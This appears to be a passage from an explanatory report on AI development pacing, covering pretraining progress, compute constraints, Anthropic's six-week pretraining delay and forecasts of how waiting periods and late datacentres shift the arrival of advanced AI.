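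Recent results give some support to the more optimistic view. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the graph shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Growth in new computing capacity worldwide didn't speed up in that time, so better methods probably explain part of the improvement. However, a jump in the size of OpenAI's own training runs could have had the same effect.

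Research probably needs computing, but not in fixed proportion to the number of ideas. If so, a shortage of chips or power would slow progress, but by less than in Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast. It would also make AI researchers more valuable, because a lab that can't buy more chips has more reason to get better results from the ones it has.

### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

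On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

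The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later as a result, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms in the meantime, and the model they start training in January can use what they learn, so most of the six weeks is not lost. A delay can still affect Anthropic's position against its rivals, even if it hardly changes when the technology arrives.

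Rules that slow the research itself have a larger effect. Amodei has also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate for superintelligence on the same group's latest model, and finds that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying, would cause a delay of 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but the total stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

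A late datacentre harms a lab more than a late training run, because it also reduces the computing available for experiments and customers. If a lab planned to have 6 GW and a 1 GW campus isn't ready, it has a sixth less computing than planned. With computing growing fourfold a year, that puts the lab about seven weeks behind schedule until the campus opens.
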